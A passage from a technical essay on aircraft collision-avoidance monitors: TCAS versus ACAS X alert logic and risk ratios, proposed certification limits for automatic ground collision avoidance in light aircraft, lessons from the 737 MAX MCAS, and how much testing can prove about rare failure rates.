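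The threshold in miles is needed because a time threshold alone would let slowly converging aircraft get too close before an alert. At a closing speed of 900 knots, aircraft cover nearly 9 nautical miles in 35 seconds. At 20 knots they cover only about 1,200 feet, a gap that a small turn by either pilot could close in moments. TCAS therefore uses the time until the other aircraft enters a protective sphere.

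Time thresholds are typically longer at higher altitudes, so alerts come earlier there, according to Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*. This suits fast traffic at cruising height, whereas long thresholds near a busy airport would set off frequent alerts. The height threshold also increases with altitude. For TCAS's predecessor, Adkins, Thomas and colleagues (1981), in *Active Beacon Collision Avoidance Logic Evaluation*, list 750 feet at low altitude, 850 feet above 18,000 feet and 950 feet above 29,000 feet.

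Once TCAS has identified a threat, it projects both a climb and a descent, chooses between them, and then selects the gentlest instruction that gives the required vertical separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet. The designers want to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The extra vertical distance makes up for projecting both aircraft along straight lines, but it causes many false alarms.

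Engineers arrived at these rules by simulating large sets of encounters, finding the ones that went badly, changing the rules and simulating again. According to the 2010 report, the result contains "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost". *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate although it changed very little.

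Most TCAS alerts are nuisance activations. Holland and colleagues attribute more than 80% of recorded US alerts to normal operations, and about half came when aircraft passed with a deliberate 500 feet of vertical separation. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* that pilots approaching parallel runways get so many nuisance alerts that some operators switch off the advisory function there. The F-16 designers feared the same response to false pull-ups.

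### Turning costs into a rule

ACAS X's designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices whose results are partly random. The 2010 report shows the method on a simplified head-on encounter, with these ingredients:

- The states record the height difference, the time to closest approach, each aircraft's vertical speed, and any alert already given. Cutting these into steps gives 2.14 million combinations.
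- The actions are to do nothing, to tell the pilot to climb, or to tell the pilot to descend.
- The transition model gives the probability of each possible state one second later. Both vertical speeds wander at random until the pilot starts to obey an alert.
- The costs are 1 for a near collision and λ for an alert.

The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach. At that moment, a state costs 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and nothing otherwise. For each state one second earlier, the computer takes every action in turn and adds its immediate cost to the average cost of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. It keeps the cheapest action and steps back another second:

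J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The result is a table of the expected cost of each action in each state. In flight, the aircraft looks up its current state and takes the action with the lowest cost.

The numbers in this one-step example are invented. The other aircraft is at nearly the same height, and alerting now leaves a 1% risk of a near collision. If the system waits a second, there is a 60% chance that the two drift apart, after which the risk is 1% with or without an alert. If they stay level, alerting then leaves a 4% risk. The penalty is λ = 0.1 for an alert and 1 for a near collision. The expected penalty is therefore 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 for alerting now and 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × (0.1 + 0.04) = 0.062 for waiting,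 so the table's entry is to wait.

This kind of delay appears in the real calculations. The 2012 article shows a notch in the alert region, where the system holds off alerting because the aircraft are nearly level with each other and there is still time to see which one ends up higher. The notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS never waits like this.

The full problem may need as many as 10 million states, but a desktop computer of 2012 could solve it in about ten minutes. It also adds penalties for strengthening an alert and for reversing one, say from "climb" to "descend", which pilots find confusing. Ending an alert earns a small reward.

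### Making alerts more expensive

In the invented example, waiting becomes the optimal choice once λ exceeds 0.02. Raising λ past that value moves the system along the operating curve, from alerting in every case with a 1% risk of a near collision to alerting in only 40% of cases with a 2.2% risk.

In 2010, Kochenderfer and colleagues measured the tradeoff between safety and alerts by raising λ from 0 to 1 and simulating 10,000 encounters at each setting. They designed the encounters to be unusually dangerous. With λ near 0, as many as 99% ended without a near collision, but the system alerted far too often. With λ near 1, it hardly alerted at all, and about 80% ended without a near collision, the same as with no system. When the researchers doubled and tripled the random vertical acceleration of the aircraft, the system needed more alerts to achieve the same safety.

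They also proved that no other rule can have the same alert rate and a lower rate of near collisions, because such a rule would have a lower expected cost than the minimum the computer had already found. The proof holds only for the modelled aircraft and a fine enough grid. In their own tests, the optimized table's near-collision rate never fell below 0.6%, while simpler rules based on estimated collision probability reached zero when they alerted often enough. *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) raises the larger worry that the probabilistic model may not represent the real world adequately.

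### Uncertain positions and speeds

The table assumes that the aircraft's state is known exactly, which is never quite true. Kochenderfer and colleagues used the sensor errors from the international standard model in their more realistic simulations. Distance errors had a standard deviation of 50 feet and bearing errors had one of 10 degrees. Altitudes were reported in steps of 25 feet and also included an altimeter bias. At 5 nautical miles, a 10-degree bearing error is a sideways error of more than 5,000 feet, ten times the horizontal limit for a near collision. Bearing errors this large make it hard to tell a collision course from a miss by a wide margin, which is a large part of why false alarms are so hard to avoid.

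TCAS uses its measurements to make a single estimate of the aircraft's positions and speeds, and sets generous thresholds to allow for error. ACAS X assigns probabilities to a set of possible states and uses them to average the table's penalties for each action before choosing one.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft will pass safely above and a 20% chance that the two aircraft are at the same altitude. In the first state, the penalty is 0.01 for doing nothing and 0.10 for descending. In the second, it is 0.80 for doing nothing and 0.15 for descending. A system that acted only on the more likely state would do nothing. ACAS X averages the penalties over both states, weighted by probability, which gives 0.168 for doing nothing and 0.11 for descending, so it would instruct the pilot to descend. Better sensors would concentrate the probability on fewer states and remove some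 of these precautionary alerts without anyone changing a threshold.

The averaging simplifies the problem by treating all uncertainty as if it will vanish one second later. Kochenderfer and colleagues consider this harmless here because climbing or descending has little effect on what the sensors can measure. It would be a bad assumption if some actions revealed much more information than others.

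### When pilots are slow

The designers of TCAS assumed that pilots take five seconds to respond to a first alert and then accelerate at a quarter of g until they reach the required vertical speed, usually 1,500 feet per minute. They assumed that pilots take 2.5 seconds to respond to later changes to the alert. Adkins and colleagues list an eight-second delay for the predecessor of TCAS.

When a pilot climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute to avoid a collision, each extra second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet. If two aircraft are level and the alert comes 25 seconds before closest approach, a pilot who responds in five seconds gains about 460 feet, and one who takes ten seconds gains about 335. With 15 seconds' notice, the faster pilot gains about 210 feet and the slower one only about 85, which is a near collision. A prompt response therefore matters more when the alert comes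 late, as it often does with ACAS X, which avoids false alarms partly by waiting. In the head-on encounter that Holland and colleagues plot, nearly all of its alerts come later than those of TCAS.

A fixed delay also distorts the computed rule. If the model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, an alert with four seconds left cannot help, so the table never gives one. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots depart from the response the logic was optimised for. ACAS X instead uses a random delay, where a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of doing so each second. If that chance is one in five, the average delay is five seconds, but about 11% of pilots have still not responded after ten. The optimisation then accounts for the benefit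 of leaving some margin for slow pilots, and of alerting at the last moment in case the pilot is quick.

Some pilots do the opposite of what the system advises. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instructions to descend despite a TCAS alert to climb, and hit an aircraft whose crew was following a TCAS alert to descend. Reversing the second crew's alert would have prevented the collision, but TCAS did not do this until engineers later changed its logic.

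Londner and Moss point out in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the usual simulations have pilots respond the same way in every encounter, whatever the geometry or the alert, and may therefore underestimate the risk of collision.

### Counting the collisions a monitor causes

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, so designers cannot measure improvements by waiting for accidents. Instead, they simulate encounters and compute the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with a collision avoidance system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near collision, and a ratio above 1 means it makes near collisions more likely.

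To calculate it, they run each encounter twice with the same random numbers, once with the system and once without. A near collision that happens in both runs is unresolved: the system missed it, alerted too late or gave advice that didn't work. One that happens only with the system is induced. So

risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / (near collisions without the system)

The unresolved part is roughly the missed-detection rate β plus the rate at which alerts fail to prevent a collision. The induced part comes from false alarms that move an aircraft into danger. Equipment failure has separate certification limits in TCAS, which designers of ground collision systems for light aircraft later borrowed.

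The simulated encounters have to resemble real traffic. Lincoln Laboratory, which developed much of both systems, built its model of US encounters from nine months of recordings by more than 120 radars. The model is a network of probabilities that captures, for example, how speed varies with altitude, and it can generate any number of new encounters. The researchers generate dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic, so that there are enough near collisions to count, and correct for this by giving those encounters less weight.

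### What the simulations found

| Study | Encounters for the risk ratio | TCAS II | ACAS X | Alerts with ACAS X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2010 | 500,000 from the US model | 5.5% | 13.6% (early prototype) | 74% fewer |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2012 | Simulated encounters, number not stated | 9.0% | 4.8% | 40% fewer |
| Holland and colleagues, 2013 | Millions from the US model | 3.6% | 1.5% | 59% fewer |

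The 2010 prototype was a computed table with λ = 0.1, a value the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It alerted in 13.1% of encounters, compared with 51.1% for TCAS, but allowed about two and a half times as many near collisions. It was seriously handicapped because it relied on a single estimate of the state and could not change an alert once given. In one simulated encounter, it told the pilot to descend below a climbing aircraft, which then levelled off, and the prototype could not respond. In the same encounter, TCAS strengthened its instruction and the aircraft missed each other. Based on the published outcome counts, about one in 1,500 of the prototype's unneeded alerts induced a near collision, compared with about one in 14,000 for TCAS.

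In the same figures, TCAS gave about 1,500 more alerts for each additional near collision it prevented. At λ = 0.1, ten alerts are as bad as one near collision, so the extra alerts far outweigh the benefit. Anyone who would accept 2,000 alerts to prevent one near collision should prefer TCAS. According to Katz and colleagues, fewer than one near collision in ten is an actual collision, so preventing an actual collision would take at least 15,000 more alerts.

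By 2013, designers no longer had to make this choice with ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen without a system, about 36 happened with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X. The share caused by the system itself (induced) fell from 1.62% to 0.81%, and the share it failed to prevent (unresolved) fell from 1.90% to 0.67%. Both systems used the existing sensors, so the improvement came from the logic.

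Holland and colleagues put the reduction in alerts from TCAS to ACAS X at 59% in their summary but 50% in one passage. They measured it by replaying more than 100,000 recorded encounters in which TCAS had alerted, from 21 busy US terminal areas. This sample contains too few situations where only ACAS X would alert, so it probably overstates the reduction. Still, the reduction is too large, and too consistent across airports, to be mostly an effect of the sample.

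The risk ratio for TCAS varies from 3.6% to 9.0% across the three studies, although the system hardly changed. Katz and colleagues cite another analysis, in which TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of 8 if one aircraft has it and 62 if both do, which correspond to ratios of about 12% and 1.6%. A risk ratio therefore depends on the set of encounters, the pilot model and the other aircraft's assumed equipment, as well as on the monitor. Sensor error also affects the ratio. The 2010 outcome counts leave out altimeter bias and give ratios of about 3.2% for TCAS and 6.4% for the prototype. Including the bias raises them to 5.5% and 13.6%.

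Pilots who ignore alerts weaken a monitor in the same way as F-16 pilots who switch theirs off. If one in ten pilots ignored alerts regardless of the danger, and the other aircraft took no action to avoid a collision, the 2013 risk ratios would rise to 13.2% for TCAS and 11.3% for ACAS X, and the 59% improvement would shrink to 14%. The effect would be smaller if pilots mostly ignored alerts when they could see the other aircraft and knew it was safe. If the simulated pilots respond the same way to both systems, the risk ratio also does not include any gain in compliance from fewer false alarms.

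### Choosing the costs

The obvious objection to ACAS X is that its designers adjusted the penalties for alerts and reversals until they liked the resulting rule, instead of finding out how bad those events are and computing the rule from that. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of adjustment in fifteen months. The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten in a single alert sequence lasting 21 seconds. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. When the existing penalties could not produce the behaviour they wanted, they could add new ones.

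The costs are settings for steering the optimiser. Taken literally, an infinite cost for a second reversal would mean that a certain collision is better than a second reversal, which nobody believes. The people who review the results make the value judgement when they decide whether to adjust the costs and run the optimiser again.

The designers largely accept this description. The 2010 report says that people may find it hard to think in relative costs, and recommends choosing the λ that meets a desired safety level. They argue that the judgement is now easier to see and revise. Engineers can check the models of sensors and pilots against data, regulators can debate a target for collisions or alerts, and a computer can produce a new table in minutes. Katz and colleagues add that existing methods can use the choices regulators, pilots and manufacturers make between examples to infer the balance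 they want.

This seems a good answer if the alternative is TCAS, whose thresholds contain the same judgement in a form that even its maintainers struggle to explain. The team also had to make less of a value judgement than the objection implies, because it required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure. A system that reduces both collisions and alerts is better under almost any weighting of the two. However, the team relaxed the requirement to match TCAS on every measure when it accepted a final version that strengthened its alerts 6% more often. ACAS X does this because it tries a gentle instruction first.

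Repeated tuning may also fit the costs too closely to the test encounters. Holland and colleagues used a separate European encounter model as a further safety check. Katz and colleagues report that ACAS X later flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary operations, which led to changes in its tracking and in the traffic alerts that precede any instruction to manoeuvre. Such flights are a good test of false alarms but are far too short to test a risk ratio, so the evidence on missed detections still comes almost entirely from simulation.

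## Ground collision avoidance in light aircraft

The three requirements behind the F-16's ground collision system contain no probabilities. A company that wants to sell a similar system for private aircraft will need some, because civil regulators expect manufacturers to show how rare each kind of failure is. In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), which proposes a set of limits for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds, such as the four-seat Cessna 172. The limits are not FAA policy. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki worked for a contractor, Blackbird Aerospace, whose team included test pilots and engineers from the F-16 and F-35 programmes.

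Accidents in private and other non-commercial flying killed 414 people in the United States in 2019, according to *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26% of fatal accidents in such flying, saving about 110 lives a year. Terrain warning systems already exist for light aircraft, but pilots often ignore or disable those that give too many false alarms.

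A light aircraft cannot perform the F-16's 5 g pull-up, since certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, but it flies slowly enough to turn away from a hill. NASA's monitor for small aircraft therefore continuously predicts three escapes: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It takes over only when the last remaining escape is about to become unavailable. Waiting this long prevents many nuisance activations but leaves no other escape if the prediction is wrong.

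### Three kinds of error and their limits

Aviation regulators grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and normally require lower probabilities for more severe failures. LeClair and colleagues apply these grades to the errors of a ground collision monitor. A limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour means one event per thousand flight hours.

| Event | Severity | Proposed limit per flight hour |
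| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuisance activation | Minor | 10⁻³ in cruise, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; 10⁻¹ in continuous flight 500 feet above it |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk | Hazardous | 10⁻⁴ near airports; 10⁻⁵ en route |
| Failure to clear terrain | Catastrophic | 10⁻³ |

A nuisance activation, such as a pull-up over a ridge the aircraft would have cleared by a modest margin, is minor because the pilot does not have to act to stay safe.

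An erroneous activation might make the aircraft climb to avoid a mountain that exists only in the terrain database. LeClair and colleagues grade such an error as major by default, because a pilot in daylight can usually see that the climb is pointless and disconnect the autopilot. In cloud, at night or close to the ground, the same error could steer the aircraft into terrain or another aircraft before the pilot understands what is happening. The error then counts as hazardous, and the limits in the table apply.

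In a failure to clear terrain, the system attempts a rescue but the aircraft still hits the ground. A complete loss of the system counts as only minor, because the pilot is then flying an ordinary light aircraft.

### Where the numbers came from

LeClair and colleagues took most of their limits from FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017), the guidance for approving TCAS on airliners. It contains three relevant limits:

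- 10⁻³ per flight hour for the installed system failing to perform its function, "from a reliability and availability perspective";
- 10⁻⁴ near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route for a false instruction to manoeuvre that results from a system failure;
- 10⁻⁴ near airports and 10⁻⁵ en route for a missing instruction when the crew has had no indication that the system has failed.

LeClair and colleagues used the first limit for both nuisance activations and failures to clear terrain, used the second for erroneous activations, and did not use the third.

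The first limit fits neither of its new uses well because it concerns how often the equipment breaks. A nuisance activation, by definition, occurs without an equipment failure, and an aircraft can hit a hill during a rescue even though every component worked. The second limit fits better, but many erroneous activations would come from bad maps or faulty logic, which do not occur at random as circuit failures do.

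The TCAS limits also differ between airports and open airspace for reasons that may not apply to terrain. Aircraft meet each other more often near airports, so a higher hourly rate of missing instructions there can still mean the same reliability per encounter. For an erroneous pull-up, the looser limit applies near airports, where the aircraft is lowest and the pilot has the least time to correct it. LeClair and colleagues would address this by aggressively suppressing activations during take-off and landing, accepting some missed detections.

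### Why a rescue system gets weaker limits

For ordinary equipment on a light aircraft, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. The proposed limit of 10⁻³ for failure to clear terrain is a thousand times less strict. LeClair and colleagues justify the difference by arguing that the usual limit assumes a failure turns a normal flight into an emergency, whereas a ground collision system takes over when a crash is already likely. If it fails, the occupants are often no worse off than they would have been without it. Requiring 10⁻⁶ could keep a system off the market even if it would succeed in nearly every rescue it attempted.

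This argument holds for failed rescues but not for erroneous activations, which begin in safe flight. LeClair and colleagues agree that erroneous activations should have a lower rate. They call the TCAS limits a thousandfold relaxation because they compare 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻⁷, the limit for hazardous failures in the strictest class of small aircraft. The ordinary limit for the light aircraft they discuss is 10⁻⁵, so the proposed limit for erroneous activations is ten times looser than usual near airports and the same as usual en route.

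Even so, a system that only just met these limits might do more harm than good. The FAA's baseline for this kind of flying is 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. If ground collision avoidance could prevent 26% of them, it would prevent one fatal accident about every 390,000 hours. For an aircraft that spends a fifth of its flying time near airports, the limits permit 2.8 dangerous erroneous activations per 100,000 hours, or about 11 for each accident prevented. If more than one in 11 of those activations ended in a fatal crash, the system would cause more fatal accidents than it prevented. LeClair and colleagues also require the risk ratio to be below one, which does more to protect pilots here than the hourly limits.

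### Failures per hour and failures per emergency

The limit of 10⁻³ for failure to clear terrain makes little sense as an hourly rate of crashes. It would allow 1,000 failed rescues per million flight hours, but preventable fatal accidents happen about 2.6 times per million hours, so a system that never prevented one would still meet the limit.

LeClair and colleagues sometimes give the figure per flight hour and sometimes treat it as the chance that the system fails in a single rescue. Only the second measures how much protection the system gives. If the system failed in one emergency out of 1,000, it would allow about 2.6 crashes per billion flight hours.

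The TCAS guidance shows how to convert between the two. It lets manufacturers assume that another aircraft presents a potential threat once every 10 hours near airports and once every 200 hours en route. Dividing the limit for unannounced missing instructions by these frequencies gives the failure rate per encounter:

- near airports, 10⁻⁴ ÷ (1/10) = 1 in 1,000;
- en route, 10⁻⁵ ÷ (1/200) = 1 in 500.

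The hourly limits differ by a factor of ten, but the protection per encounter is nearly the same. A similar conversion for terrain would require an estimate of how often light aircraft are in danger of hitting the ground, which the proposal does not include.

An hourly equipment-failure rate can still help estimate the chance that the system is not working when the pilot needs it, provided someone also specifies how long a fault can stay hidden. Suppose the equipment fails once in 1,000 hours. If it tests itself before every two-hour flight, the chance that it is not working at a random moment in flight is about 0.1%. If nobody notices a fault until an inspection every 100 hours, the chance is nearly 5%. A pilot who knows the system has failed can fly higher or stay out of the mountains, which is presumably why the TCAS guidance is stricter about failures that the crew doesn't know about.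 This is also a good reason to restore the limit that LeClair and colleagues left out.

### Beating an average pilot

LeClair and colleagues also propose a rule that does not depend on hourly rates. When the system takes over, it should be less likely to hit the ground than an average pilot would be with the same time left to react. Their formal wording, however, compares the system's chance of success with the pilot's chance of catastrophe. Under a literal reading of that wording, if one pilot in 1,000 would crash, a system that saved two aircraft in 1,000 would pass. Their worked example shows that they mean to compare failure rates.

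The example uses a criterion from US Air Force flight testing, where a dive counts as high risk once less than 2.5 seconds remain to begin a recovery. High risk means that at least one such dive in 1,000 would hit the ground, so a system that takes over at that point should fail in fewer than one activation in 1,000. This is a better basis for the 10⁻³ limit than the TCAS equipment figure, although LeClair and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated these risk levels statistically.

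Their rule makes early activation harder to justify. They consider it acceptable to take over from a disoriented civilian pilot with 4 to 10 seconds left, much earlier than the 1.5 seconds that F-16 pilots tolerated. But an alert pilot with 10 seconds left would almost never crash, so the system would have to be almost perfect to do better.

The result also depends on the mix of pilots included in the average. Suppose that, at the moment of activation, alert pilots would crash one time in 10,000 and disoriented pilots half the time. If one pilot in 100 is disoriented, the average crash rate is 0.5%, and a system that fails in 1.5% of activations does worse than the pilots it replaces. If one in ten is disoriented, the average is 5% and the same system is clearly better. Reducing false alarms would raise the proportion of disoriented pilots at activation, so a designer could pass this test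 by making the monitor more selective, without improving the recovery manoeuvre.

### When designers count on the pilot to correct a false activation

LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX to warn that a safety system must avoid causing accidents as well as prevent them. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. False sensor readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

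The FAA's review of the aircraft (2022) lists three safety issues with MCAS: it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, it could reset and repeat its command, and it had too much authority over the trim. One bad reading could therefore cause repeated false activations, and the pilots had to counter each one.

Boeing's safety assessments had assumed that pilots would do so promptly. According to the trade magazine Flying, the company expected them to recognise an MCAS malfunction as runaway trim, a fault they already trained for. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the FAA guidance behind such assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. In the accident flights, the crews faced other alarms at the same time as the false MCAS commands.

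An FAA official told Congress in September 2019 that the revised MCAS design compares both angle-of-attack sensors. Air101 (2019) reports that MCAS cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it can operate only once unless the problem has been completely resolved. Requiring the sensors to agree makes false activations less likely but missed ones more likely, which is a sensible trade when a false activation can bring down the aircraft. Limiting MCAS to one activation makes the remaining false activations less dangerous.

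The proposal for light aircraft includes similar precautions. The collision monitor sends its commands through the ordinary autopilot, which limits how fast and how far they can move the controls, and the pilot can always disconnect it. An erroneous activation must also trigger a distinct alert, backed by a procedure in the flight manual. These measures should prevent the most violent failures, but the default grade of major still depends on the pilot responding correctly. In cloud, a pilot whose aircraft suddenly climbs and turns has to decide whether the system has failed or is avoiding terrain. Training pilots to trust the system would make them less likely to interrupt a necessary maneuver, but probably also slower to interrupt an erroneous one.

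### How much error and delay to allow

LeClair and colleagues refer designers to existing standards for position and speed accuracy rather than setting a noise budget of their own. Their proposal requires the system to go into standby when its navigation data become too poor. One test in the standard for terrain warnings includes altitude errors of up to 200 feet. LeClair and colleagues expect a system based on satellite navigation to go into standby before its altitude error gets that large, so an error of that size would cause a loss of protection rather than a false pull-up.

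The heights also come from the terrain-warning standard. In cruise, the system must keep the aircraft 200 feet clear of the ground and let pilots fly undisturbed at 500 feet. Near airports, the figures are 100 and 250 feet. The 300-foot difference in cruise has to cover errors in position, terrain data and the predicted path, and the height the aircraft loses during recovery.

Latency reduces that space. The standard calls for equipment that can update its alerts at least once a second. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses 33 feet between updates at that rate, and LeClair and colleagues say that one update a second has historically been too slow to avoid nuisance activations. Removing the pilot from the response saves more height than this, because the standard allows a pilot three seconds to react in cruise, during which the same aircraft would lose 100 feet.

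For that descent, the standard requires a warning by 317 feet, which allows 200 feet of clearance, 100 feet for the pilot's delay and 17 feet for the pull-up. Most of this margin is a fixed height, so the time it represents varies widely with the descent rate.

| Descent rate | Time to impact at the latest permitted warning in cruise |
| --- | --- |
| 250 feet per minute | 51 seconds |
| 500 feet per minute | 27 seconds |
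| 2,000 feet per minute | 9 seconds |
| 4,000 feet per minute | 6 seconds |

An automatic system that followed this rule would take control from a pilot in a gentle descent nearly a minute before impact. LeClair and colleagues criticise fixed heights for this reason and prefer to measure time, as the F-16's designers did. But they still require the 200-foot clearance. At a descent rate of 250 feet per minute, that clearance accounts for 48 of the 51 seconds, and automation removes only the other three.

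The standard's limit on early alerts is too lenient to compensate. Blackbird flew an experimental version of NASA's system on 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours. Its test pilots judged some of the activations to be nuisances, but all of them passed the standard's test for unwanted alerts. LeClair and colleagues still describe the system as low-nuisance.

### The University of Tulsa's evaluation

Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested a version of the same NASA software on a much larger scale. They measured its missed detections in simulation and its false alarms on recordings of real flights.

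In the simulations, a virtual Cessna 172 started at random places over 2,500 square miles of southern California, with random speeds, bank angles of up to 60 degrees and winds of up to about 35 knots. One autopilot was set to fly it towards the ground. The NASA monitor checked for danger once a second and, when it activated, a second autopilot flew the recovery. Of 64,493 runs, 49,804 led to an activation, and 771 of those ended in a crash, so the system protected the aircraft in 98.45% of activations. The only run that crashed without an activation started so close to the ground that the researchers discarded it.

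Many of the failures happened near stall speed and in steep mountains, where a Cessna has little power to climb away. Escapes to the left failed in 3.4% of activations, compared with 1.2% for escapes to the right, probably because the researchers had not tuned the path prediction well enough for left turns. In a separate test, crosswinds and other steady winds above 10 knots pushed turning aircraft further from their predicted paths than the researchers considered acceptable, in one case by 200 feet.

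To measure false alarms, Hook and colleagues used position broadcasts from Cessna 172s flying around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles between January and April 2021. They reconstructed each aircraft's attitude from its path and then ran the monitor on the reconstructed flights. Over 8,241 flight segments totaling about 3,377 hours, the monitor would have activated 6,757 times, about twice an hour, and at least once in 34% of the segments.

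Most of these activations happened close to runways. The software already suppressed activations inside rectangles around known runways, which had cut the total for March from 3,482 to 1,819. But aircraft often triggered the monitor just before they entered a rectangle, and pilots practising repeated landings could trigger it on every circuit. Noise in the satellite positions also made some aircraft appear to be beside the runway when they were on it. A few activations were justified, including some during practice emergency landings. Others came from corrupt altitude data, which affected less than 1% of the recordings.

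| | Tulsa result | Proposed limit | Difference in conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to clear terrain | 1.55% of activations | 0.1%, if read per activation | Random simulated dives, some near stall speed or in mountains |
| Activations in normal flight | About 2 per hour | 0.001 per hour in cruise; 0.1 per hour in continuous low flight over mountains | Mostly take-offs, landings and practice circuits around one airport |

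The failure rate is about 15 times the proposed limit. With nearly 50,000 activations, chance cannot explain the gap, but the choice of dives could explain part of it. Real pilots may get into trouble at safer speeds or over gentler hills than those in the random starting conditions. On the other hand, the researchers had tuned the monitor's path prediction to the same simulated aircraft and autopilot that flew the recoveries, so the prediction would match a real Cessna less closely.

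The false-alarm result is harder to excuse. The cruise limit does not apply to landings, and the proposal has no separate figure for nuisance activations near airports. But if only one in 100 of the recorded activations happened in cruise, that would be about 68 in at most 3,377 hours, or 20 times the cruise limit. In the simulations, most recoveries also passed well above the 50-foot buffer the monitor was meant to protect, which suggests that it tends to act too early. Some of this bias is deliberate. NASA's compressed terrain map is designed to overestimate terrain height, and over the test area it was typically about 15 feet too high, which makes the monitor safer but also makes it intervene earlier.

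Hook and colleagues conclude that the system leans towards high protection and high nuisance, and suggest that it may be worth giving up some protection to reduce the nuisance. This is reasonable because pilots can switch the system off. Lowering the protection rate from 98.45% to 95% would be offset if it persuaded pilots to keep the system on for 3.5% more of the dangerous situations. There is plenty of room to reduce interruptions. At two activations an hour, the system would interrupt pilots about 780,000 times for each fatal accident it had a chance to prevent. Even at the proposed cruise limit, it would do so about 390 times.

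### What testing can prove

If an event happens at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). After T hours with no events, any rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time can be ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives the limit λ = 3.0 / T, often called the rule of three.

Even with no unwanted activations, Blackbird's 61.3 hours would have shown only that the rate was below about 0.05 per hour. That bound would satisfy the limit of 10⁻¹ for low flight over mountains, if all the hours had been flown in those conditions, but it is 50 times the cruise limit.

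| Limit per flight hour | Hours without an event needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 10⁻¹ | 30 |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |

One aircraft would have to fly non-stop for 34 years to accumulate 300,000 hours. A single event during that time would raise the requirement to about 474,000 hours, and a change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

Recorded flights make the nuisance limit much easier to test. The Tulsa recordings were long enough to have confirmed a rate below 10⁻³ per hour if the monitor had never activated during them. Simulation likewise makes the limit on failed rescues easier to test, because 3,000 successful recoveries in a row would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 activations, as long as the simulated dives resemble real ones.

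Erroneous activations are the hardest to test for. Replaying old flights does not expose faults in the new system's sensors and wiring, and flying over Los Angeles does not expose map errors in Alaska. LeClair and colleagues report that nearly all the serious deficiencies first found in military versions involved inaccurate, corrupt or missing terrain data. They doubt that flight tests or simulator sessions alone can establish the failure rates, and recommend large numbers of randomised simulations.

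Engineers can also use a diagram called a fault tree to break a rare event into more common ones. Suppose an erroneous activation requires both a sensor fault and a failure of the check that should catch it. Engineers need 3,000 fault-free hours to show that sensor faults happen less than once in 1,000 hours. To show that the check misses fewer than one fault in 100, they need to inject about 300 faults and have the check catch them all. Together, these results support a rate of erroneous activation below 10⁻⁵ per hour, with slightly less confidence than a direct flight demonstration but a hundredth of the flying time.

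The accuracy of this calculation depends on whether the list of causes is complete and the causes are independent. The first safety assessment of MCAS included an assumption about pilots that turned out to be false. Boeing produced a new assessment with new fault trees for the revised version, and an expert panel accepted it, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022).

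Fault trees also cannot give a meaningful failure rate for a mistake in the software's logic, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. Regulators instead require developers to follow a process whose strictness depends on how much harm the software could cause. TCAS software that generates instructions must meet Level B, the second strictest of five levels. LeClair and colleagues propose Level C, the next level down, for light aircraft, although their software would fly the manoeuvre itself.

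## Satellite navigation integrity monitoring

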